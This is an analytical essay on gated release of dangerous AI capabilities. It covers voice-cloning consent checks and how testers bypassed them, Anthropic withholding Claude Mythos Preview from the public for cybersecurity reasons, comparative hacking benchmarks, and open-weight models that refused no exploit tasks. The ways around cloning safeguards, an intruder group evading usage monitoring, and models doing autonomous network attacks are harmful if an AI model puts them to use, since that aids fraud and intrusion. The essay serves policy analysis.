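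OpenAI also began showing the technology to senior policymakers in summer 2023. Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* notes that US regulators outlawed AI-generated voices in robocalls in February 2024. But voters in New Hampshire had received calls imitating Joe Biden's voice the month before, which is enough to explain the ban without OpenAI's demonstrations. OpenAI could also have given those demonstrations whether or not it planned to sell the model.

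The argument from complicity does not depend on any effect on the market. A company that sells a cloning tool to a fraudster contributes to the fraud, even if the fraudster could easily have bought another tool. Consumer Reports wants regulators to hold companies accountable when they "knowingly facilitate fraud", and the Consumer Federation accuses Speechify of facilitating scams by selling a cheap tool with virtually no safeguards. Claburn reports that the researcher who wrote Consumer Reports' study of cloning products conceded that open-source software complicates matters but still thought it worthwhile to press American companies.

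This is a good reason for a developer to refuse to sell to people it expects to commit fraud, but a weaker reason to refuse everyone, because a developer that checks its customers carefully is much less implicated in what a few of them do. Refusing everyone also turns away honest customers, such as patients who have lost their voices. The harm to them was probably modest here, because they could go to another seller. The safety benefit was probably modest too, because fraudsters could do the same.

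### How well the sellers' gates worked

In March 2025 Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six products lacked basic protection against cloning someone without permission. The testers used existing audio of a Consumer Reports employee. NBC Miami and IT Brew (2025) describe the check each product made:

| Product | Check before cloning | Way around it |
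|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo | Tick a box to confirm permission | Tick the box |
| Resemble AI | Record the voice live | Play a recording from a computer |
| Descript | Record a set consent statement | Clone the statement with another service |

Two of the six had a technical check, and only Descript's was even somewhat effective. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the study had a small sample and relied partly on companies' self-reports, and that some companies did not reply. These limits hardly affect the finding about tick-boxes, which anyone could confirm by opening an account.

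In 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate had already used the workaround for consent statements. Descript, Invideo AI and Veed each required a consent statement, so the center's researchers generated one in the politician's voice with a different tool and uploaded it. The check blocked none of their 120 attempts. Of these, 99 produced convincing recordings and 21 produced poor imitations.

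A recorded consent statement is therefore only as reliable as the least careful seller on the market. Someone who has already cloned a voice elsewhere also has little need to clone it again. The check may stop a careful company's product from being used in a fraud, but it will not prevent the fraud. In this respect, it achieves about as much as refusing to sell.

Lists of blocked voices worked better, but only for the people on them. ElevenLabs stopped all 25 attempts to clone five American and British politicians. It had not listed the three European Union politicians in the test, and 14 of the 15 attempts to clone them succeeded. Such a list can protect candidates in an election, but no company can list everyone whose voice a scammer might copy.

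Watermarks can help a social network or an investigator trace a recording later, but they do little to help someone who has just answered a call from a cloned voice.

Sixteen months after the Consumer Reports study, the Consumer Federation tested Speechify again. Speechify now asked users to read out a script, but it accepted any words and let users skip the step by uploading a file. The testers cloned Biden's voice from a speech and reproduced the New Hampshire message. The federation is a campaigning organisation and described the test in a one-sided draft legal complaint, but the test is simple enough for others to repeat.

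Laws may influence companies that sell voice cloning more than other companies' decisions to withhold their models do. xAI offers its cloning service only in the United States and excludes Illinois, according to Tech Dev Notes (2026). The exclusion is probably due to the state's strict law on biometric data, which covers voiceprints.

OpenAI's current gate also relies on a consent recording, which a cloned voice might fake. But OpenAI approves each customer first, so it knows whom to cut off, whereas Speechify asks only for an email address. Unlike a refusal to sell, this approach lets hospitals and businesses use the technology, and it gives a fraudster little that Speechify doesn't already sell. Refusing to sell would be safer only if OpenAI's model could do harm that the substitutes could not and approved customers were likely to misuse it or pass it on.

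## Claude Mythos Preview: withheld from the public and given to defenders, April to June 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations under terms that limited them to cybersecurity work. The delay was more useful than OpenAI's delay over voice cloning, because software makers could patch the flaws that Mythos Preview could find and exploit, while OpenAI could do little beyond urging banks to stop identifying customers by voice. The organisations had 63 days before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on 9 June.

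### What the model could do

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers used the model to search for software flaws. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system and gave Mythos Preview a short prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. Separate copies then examined different files, starting with the most likely. Each copy read the code, guessed at a flaw, ran the program to test the guess, and reported either no flaw or a flaw with a demonstration attack. A final copy checked the reports and discarded flaws that were real but trivial.

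One search found a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone remotely crash a computer running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, found the repair in OpenBSD's public records, dated 25 March, and confirmed the age of the surrounding code.

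The model's users needed little skill. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a way to take over a program remotely, left it running overnight, and had a complete exploit in the morning.

Mythos Preview's clearest improvement was in exploiting software flaws, which is a separate skill from finding them. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test left out Firefox's sandbox, a barrier that keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer, and nearly every success relied on the same two bugs. Mythos Preview still beat the earlier models without those two bugs. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*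 (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls this skill at exploiting flaws one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting the model.

Some older tests had become too easy to be informative. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench capture-the-flag challenges that Anthropic gave it, on all ten tries. On CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce known flaws in real software from a description, it scored 0.83, against 0.67 for Opus 4.6.

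The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where an attacker must complete 32 linked steps to take full control. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

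The model failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. But AISI later tested the version that Anthropic's partners received, which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Neither network had active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a foothold, but AISI could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones.

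Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and estimated that the model was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Those benchmarks mostly measure how well a model exploits flaws. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding them, because Anthropic's partners also began spending far more on the search. The partners might have found some of the same flaws by searching as hard with a model already on sale.

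### Why Anthropic held it back

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the company to withhold the model. Under that policy, Anthropic assessed dangers such as biological weapons and models acting against their developers' wishes, and it judged the risk of catastrophe low. It chose to withhold the model largely because of the cybersecurity results.

The obstacle to a gated release was that attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things. A programmer who wants to repair a flaw and a criminal who wants to use it both begin by asking the model to find one. Anthropic's safety classifiers sorted requests into three groups:

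- prohibited uses, such as writing a computer worm, which almost nobody needs for honest work;
- high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, which some defenders do need;
- ordinary dual uses, such as looking for vulnerabilities, which are mostly harmless.

Anthropic planned to block the first group and most of the second in a public release. It monitored its Glasswing partners but blocked nothing, so that they could test their own systems as an attacker would.

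In a progress report of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to keep such a model from causing severe harm. It repeated this on 2 June in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), qualifying the claim about other developers with "to our knowledge". It released Fable 5 a week later. Anthropic must therefore either have been close to finishing its safeguards on 2 June or have settled for weaker ones than it had described.

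Anthropic also thought withholding would work only temporarily. It expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and feared that some would release them without safeguards.

### Who got access

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement, names eleven partners. Seven sell hardware, software or cloud services: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom. The other four are the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Anthropic chose them because their systems make up a large part of what attackers can target. It admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software to the project. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security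 groups.

The head start was longer than 63 days for some users. Anthropic's staff had used the model since 24 February, 105 days before Fable 5, and many partners had already used it for several weeks when Anthropic announced the programme.

Other organisations had a much shorter head start. On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included organisations in power, water, healthcare and communications, sectors with few members in the first group. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, so the new group had the model for at most a week before the public got Fable 5. Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg's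 *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

By October, Anthropic had shifted from withholding to trusted access. That month it moved Glasswing's members into its expanded Cyber Verification Program, which offers vetted security teams three levels of access.

### Uninvited users

A few people in a private Discord chat began using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg reported this two weeks later, when the group still had access. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices leaked in a hack of Mercor, an AI training start-up, according to a summary of Bloomberg's report in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).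 Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity purposes. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems.

Anthropic's classifiers looked for signs of hacking, so the group may have gone unnoticed because it avoided hacking. An intruder who used the model for attacks might have triggered the monitoring, but this incident did not test that.

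David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, thought a leak was inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Lindner also inferred that China must already have the model if a Discord group did, but offered no evidence beyond the group's success. The first argument is stronger. Each organisation Anthropic adds gives another defender a head start, but also adds employees and contractors whose accounts an attacker could steal. Anthropic could cut off such an attacker by closing the stolen account, because the weights had not leaked.

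### What the partners found and fixed

After a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two grades. Most had found hundreds each, and several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Its team thought the model had a lower false-alarm rate than human testers.

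Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had repaired in total. The best-documented case is Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which released fixes for 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 two weeks after the announcement. Mozilla's earlier work with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148, according to a Mozilla post quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*. Mythos Preview's contribution was to find so many bugs at once. Mozilla said it had seen none that an elite human researcher could not have found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*.

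Other partners also sped up their repairs. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

Public records show a similar surge. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, had entered in the main public register. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. A later Epoch AI count put the June total at more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure from before the announcement. Large software makers usually publish a flaw once they have a fix, so these figures are a better measure of repair than the partners' 10,000 discoveries. But OpenAI was running a similar effort called Daybreak, and many people were looking harder for bugs, so Mythos Preview accounts for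 only part of the increase.

### The open-source findings, from discovery to repair

Anthropic also used the model itself, on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. It publishes the results on a dashboard, which makes this the only part of the effort that outsiders can follow from discovery to repair. The latest figures cover all Claude models:

| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Patched |
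|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| Late August | 26,153 | about 2,500 | 421 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

The first column shows the number of flaws Claude suspected, before anyone had checked them. By 22 May, Claude had rated 6,202 of the 23,019 suspected flaws as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of these and judged 1,587 to be real flaws and 1,094 to be high or critical. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75.

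The last count before Fable 5 was on 22 May, the 45th of the 63 days. By then, Anthropic knew of patches for 97 of the open-source flaws it had reported, about 6%. That share had doubled to 12% by November. But Anthropic kept reporting flaws faster than maintainers fixed them, so the number of reported flaws without a known patch roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

The November totals would have been higher under the old counting method. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many reported findings turned out to be duplicates, so the company stopped counting them. Anthropic may also miss some repairs, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. The dashboard counts patches that maintainers have released, but many users may not have installed them.

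### Why repair lagged

The first delay came before maintainers learned of the flaws. For most of the flaws it sent to outside reviewers, Anthropic or a reviewing firm had to reproduce the problem, reassess its severity, check for an existing fix and write a detailed report. In May, Anthropic had yet to report 827 confirmed flaws. In November, around 28,000 candidate flaws had neither gone through outside review nor reached a maintainer.

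Patrick Garrity, who follows the project for the security company VulnCheck, calculated in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026) that at the pace of the first 60 days, Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report everything it had found by May. The estimate is somewhat high because some candidates are false alarms that Anthropic will never report. Anthropic has saved time by sending some findings to maintainers without outside review, sometimes at their request, but the maintainers then have to check those findings themselves.

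Many maintainers are volunteers who were already busy. Daniel Stenberg, lead maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, closed the project's reward scheme for bug reports after a flood of worthless ones written by AI. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), he says the reports changed to "high quality chaos" in about March 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Good reports take longer to deal with than bad ones because somebody has to act on them, and in April Stenberg was spending hours a day on them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly to give them time to design patches.

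Anthropic said that high- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average. In May that average could include only bugs that maintainers had already patched, so it probably understates how long the rest will take. Anthropic also said that it was still early in the customary 90 days and that it expected many more patches soon. More patches did arrive, but by November the 90 days had ended for every flaw reported in May, and total patches were still fewer than half of the 1,596 reports made by then.

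Companies repaired their own code much faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product for businesses, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities using Claude Opus 4.7. That model was already on public sale and was weaker than Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic says this is because these customers were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers who receive reports from outsiders. A company can tell its staff to prioritize repairs, and it does not have to persuade a stranger that a bug is real. The two counts may include flaws of different seriousness, but the gap is so large that the number of people available to make repairs seems to have mattered more than access to the best model.

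Firefox is also open source, so access to the code does not explain the difference. Mozilla has a dedicated Firefox team, which had been working on AI-found bugs around the clock since February. A volunteer project would probably have taken far longer to fix the same 271 flaws.

### Disputes over the counts

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) called the programme a "fantastic PR move", noted that almost nothing had been patched, and objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it.

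Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing a hash for each finding it reports or plans to report. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it doesn't reveal the document's contents. When Anthropic later publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the document hasn't changed. The list of hashes, called the disclosure ledger, can prove that Anthropic had a finding by a certain date, but not that the finding was real or serious. Publishing more detail about unpatched flaws would have helped attackers.

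The ledger also listed fewer fixes than the dashboard. In June it showed only 27 fixed flaws, while the dashboard had already listed 97 patches in May. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that in September the ledger marked 202 flaws as fixed, while the dashboard listed 421 as patched. Timing may explain part of the gap, since Anthropic hides a flaw's details in the ledger until its disclosure period ends, and it updated the ledger only occasionally. Garrity suspected that Anthropic had used AI to compile the ledger without enough checking.

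Garrity divided the 202 repairs by all 26,153 candidates and got 0.8%. That figure makes the repair effort look worse than it was, because maintainers cannot repair flaws that nobody has reported to them. The repairs were about 9% of the roughly 2,300 flaws that the ledger listed as reported or fixed.

The doubts about severity are better founded. At the launch, Carlini and colleagues wrote that human experts had agreed exactly with Claude's rating in 89% of 198 reports. But Garrity looked at the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, and counted 91.5% that Claude called high or critical, against only 51.3% for the maintainers. Maintainers know best whether an attacker can reach the faulty code, though they had rated only some of the flaws. Garrity also complained that the ledger left out the measurements behind each rating, so nobody could see where Claude went wrong. Anthropic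 acknowledged in the ledger that Claude's ratings were generally higher than the outside reviewers', and it publishes all three sets of ratings.

Anthropic did not say who rated the severity of the partners' 10,000 flaws. If Claude did, and overrated them to the same degree, between 5,000 and 6,000 would still count as serious, which is a large number to find in a month.

Reviewers confirmed 90.6% of the findings they had examined by May and 94.2% of those examined by November. These rates include real bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that a maintainer may decide not to fix, so the share that was both new and worth fixing is lower. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure.

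Garrity questioned the rate of real flaws because the ledger had more withdrawn or duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones. But a withdrawal is weak evidence of a false alarm, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when someone else has already reported the bug or when an edit to the description changes its hash.

The curl project had a worse experience. Mythos Preview flagged five flaws in curl, and the maintainers accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. But curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world and had already been through several AI scanners, so there was less left to find than in most projects.

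### Defenders outside the programme

The eleven named launch partners were all American, and most were very large technology companies. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even after the June expansion, Glasswing reached at most about one in a thousand of them.

Smaller organisations benefited indirectly. A hospital that uses Firefox gets Mozilla's repairs when it installs the update, and does not need to run Mythos Preview itself. Anthropic chose partners whose software many others rely on, so the protection extended far beyond the partners themselves.

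But shared software is only one way into a network. Anthropic's system card describes tests on simulated networks with outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, all of which are common in real organisations. Patches from Microsoft or Mozilla can't fix reused passwords. AISI showed that attacks were possible on small, weakly defended networks, whose owners were the least likely to have been in Glasswing. Lindner also expected smaller companies to suffer most from AI-assisted attacks, because they would struggle to keep up.

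These defenders could still use public models to look for flaws, and Anthropic offered qualifying security teams the software its partners had used with Mythos Preview. Open-source maintainers could apply for access to the model itself. Willison, who was not a partner, thought giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

Anthropic could have admitted many more defenders by vetting them individually, as its Cyber Verification Program already did for weaker models. In June, Anthropic said it intended to do this for Mythos-class capabilities. Starting earlier would have helped some of the smaller defenders, but it would also have meant more accounts to watch and more chances of a leak.

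Access could also depend on governments. After a US export order in June, early testers including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos kept access to the preview model, but the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its access, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026).

### Whether the head start stopped attacks

Anthropic has described one crime that the model helped to stop. A criminal broke into a bank customer's email account, made fake phone calls and tried to transfer $1.5 million. The bank, a Glasswing partner, used Mythos Preview to detect and prevent the transfer. Because this was fraud detection, it is little evidence of how well the programme served its main purpose of repairing software flaws.

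A flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, is a better example of what the repairs could prevent. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that would have let an attacker forge the certificates browsers use to verify websites, so that a fake bank site would look real. The library's maintainers have patched the flaw. Anthropic gave no sign that criminals already knew of it, so nobody can tell whether the patch prevented an attack.

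The same uncertainty applies to the rest. Counting the attacks prevented would require knowing which flaws attackers would have found in those weeks and used before the makers fixed them. That can't be worked out from the number of discoveries or patches.

Some indirect evidence suggests that other people were finding the same flaws. Garrity identified 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and in June described an OpenSSL flaw that the security start-up AISLE had found and helped to fix well before Anthropic's report. If other defenders could find these flaws, some attackers probably could too. This makes the repairs more valuable, but it also makes Anthropic's queue more worrying, because defenders have no protection if an attacker finds a flaw that has been waiting there for months.

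## How quickly other developers matched Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic expected many companies to have models comparable to Claude Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 generally available within 18 days, and it performed about as well as Mythos Preview on several hacking tests. But it was clearly weaker at building exploits, and OpenAI's safeguards kept most users from using its full abilities. A downloadable model with similar skill at attacking networks did not appear until November.

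Days in this table run from 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

| Date in 2026 | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April at the latest | 18 | GPT-5.5 is on general release |
| 30 April | 23 | British testers report that GPT-5.5 completed the same simulated network attack as Mythos Preview, the first rival to do so |
| 9 June | 63 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public |
| 16 June | 70 | The Chinese company Z.ai releases GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model at hacking, roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 |
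| Late July | about 111 | Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, publishes the weights of Kimi K3, which completed the attack once in ten attempts |
| July at the latest | 115 or earlier | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 beats Mythos Preview at building exploits |
| November | 208–237 | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matches Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at simulated network attacks |

The first date, 25 April, is when a security tester added results for GPT-5.5 to a public log, *Pentest Tests* (raesene, 2026), so OpenAI may have released the model slightly earlier.

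### What the tests measure

Five tests have results for several of these models.

| Test | What the model starts with | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A foothold in a simulated company network of about 20 machines | Complete a 32-step attack |
| CTF-Archive | One of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges | Retrieve the hidden string |
| CyberGym | A description of one of 1,507 old flaws | Crash the program |
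| ExploitBench | A vulnerable copy of Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the patch for one of 41 flaws | Build the most powerful exploit it can |
| ExploitGym | A description of one of 898 flaws, with standard protections switched off | Run its own code on the target |

The Last Ones belongs to AISI, and CTF-Archive belongs to AISI's US government counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

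ExploitBench and ExploitGym come closest to measuring the skill that led Anthropic to withhold the model. ExploitBench puts a model in the position of an attacker who has read a patch that many users have not installed. It awards points for 16 abilities, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker likes. ExploitGym counts only the last of these, and its creators told Epoch AI that probably only 60–70% of the flaws allow it, so no model can score 100%.

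CyberGym only requires a model to cause a crash. Epoch AI suspects that the best models are close to the maximum score, so similar scores are weak evidence of how the models compare. It also found no benchmark for discovering flaws in source code that was still hard enough to distinguish the best models. The lack of such a benchmark is one reason for the long dispute over whether Mythos Preview was unusual.

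Anthropic supported the development of ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and its own model, Mythos Preview, came first on both. But CAISI also found it well ahead when running its own version of ExploitBench.

### GPT-5.5 and its successors

GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that defenders were losing their head start faster than expected. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%. These results are too close to rank the two models, especially since AISI had given Mythos Preview 73% a few weeks earlier.

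However, AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the newer version used by Anthropic's partners completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. So the people who said in early May that GPT-5.5 had caught up were comparing it with a weaker version than the one Anthropic was withholding.

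CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares four models on the same two tests, with scores in per cent:

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 |

GPT-5.5 was slightly better than Mythos Preview at capture-the-flag challenges but much worse at exploits, scoring 16 points lower on ExploitBench. The standard error on that benchmark was only about one point, so the gap is real. On Epoch AI's combined index, GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend and Mythos Preview about seven, although the confidence intervals overlap.

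OpenAI's GPT-5.6 beat Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, according to SC Media. Mythos Preview's lead in exploits over rival companies' models therefore lasted about three months.

By December the best closed models were far ahead of Mythos Preview. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) introduces Zero Energy, a simulated company network that had passed a security review and had no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs with its safeguards off. Mythos 5, which is modestly stronger than Mythos Preview, failed on all 12 of its runs.

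### OpenAI's trusted access scheme

GPT-5.5's scores overstate what an ordinary customer could do with it, because CAISI (2026) tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off and notes that the public versions have them on. To get the same performance, a criminal with a GPT-5.5 account still needed to jailbreak the model or pass as a defender.

OpenAI offers vetted defenders fewer restrictions through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. A week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of security teams. Project Glasswing had about 50 organisations at the time. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI again reserved the strongest defensive abilities for members of the programme, according to SC Media.

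Some sceptics argued that Mythos Preview could not be so dangerous, because GPT-5.5 had similar scores and its launch caused no catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe could also support gating, since OpenAI sold this strong hacking model to the public behind safeguards. But it is weak evidence for either view, because GPT-5.5 was worse at exploits than Mythos Preview, and many ordinary break-ins could happen without causing a catastrophe.

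### How far behind the open-weight models were

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6, released in February. The 7-month figure comes from The Last Ones, a network test on which GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and further behind on the network test.

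CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's hacking skills to be similar to those of Opus 4.6. Lags in general ability can be longer. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

A lag in months also corresponds to a difference in ability. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete, measured by how long an expert would take, was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the leading model can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long (2^(4/4.7)) as a model four months behind can, and about 2.8 times as long (2^(7/4.7)) as a model seven months behind can. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above this trend, so the gap in ability was probably wider in the spring. If progress speeds up, the same lag will mean a larger gap.

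Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model known to complete The Last Ones. AISI and CAISI tested it together in July, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. It succeeded once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. By then, four publicly released closed models had already completed the attack.

Kimi K3 did much worse at exploits. It scored 32% on ExploitBench and never managed to run code of its choice, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

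Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in October, and its weights were published in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first open-weight model to reach that level on the institute's new simulated networks. One of these, Doing Life, is a small company network with antivirus software on every machine. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. Neither could break into Zero Energy.

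AISI concluded that its estimate of 4 to 7 months had broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5 (Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*). Seven to eight months passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the publication of Kimi's weights, and this interval is the better measure of how long the withheld ability took to become openly available.

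That figure covers only attacks on networks. AISI did not test Kimi K3.1 Pro on exploit development, so it may still trail Mythos Preview there. The most recent open-weight result on ExploitBench, Kimi K3's 32%, was far below Mythos Preview's 57%.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027, according to Martin. Some of those closed models can break into Zero Energy.

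### Why the lag in real attacks may differ

The simulated networks have no active defenders, so a clumsy attack that a real security team would have stopped can succeed in the test. If open-weight models are clumsier, their real lag is longer than the measured lag.

There is some evidence that open-weight models are less reliable than closed ones. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. But the model solved none of Irregular's open-ended research tasks on real targets. Irregular thinks the remaining gap has less to do with basic knowledge of hacking than with keeping a long operation on course after setbacks. The newsletter Import AI (2026) similarly suggests that open-weight models can look strong while generalising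 less well than closed ones. Its author, Jack Clark, co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models.

Public benchmarks, including ExploitBench and CTF-Archive, may also overstate some models' abilities. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that CAISI wrote.

Hardware is another obstacle, because Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer to run. For a model this large, Commey starts measuring time when a user has both the weights and the means to run them. But an attacker can rent the hardware or use someone else's hosted copy.

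Weak safeguards on some rival models make the real lag shorter. GLM-5.2 refused nothing when CAISI asked it to develop exploits, and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, even without a jailbreak. For a criminal who can't get past OpenAI's or Anthropic's filters, an unguarded model several months behind the frontier may be the best tool available. AISI used the hosted version of Kimi, so such a criminal could probably have started using it in October, before Moonshot published the weights.

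Open-weight models can also be very cheap to run. A full-length run on AISI's networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A successful run with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same and three in ten runs succeed, each break-in costs around $140. An attacker with thousands of possible targets can afford many failures at that price.

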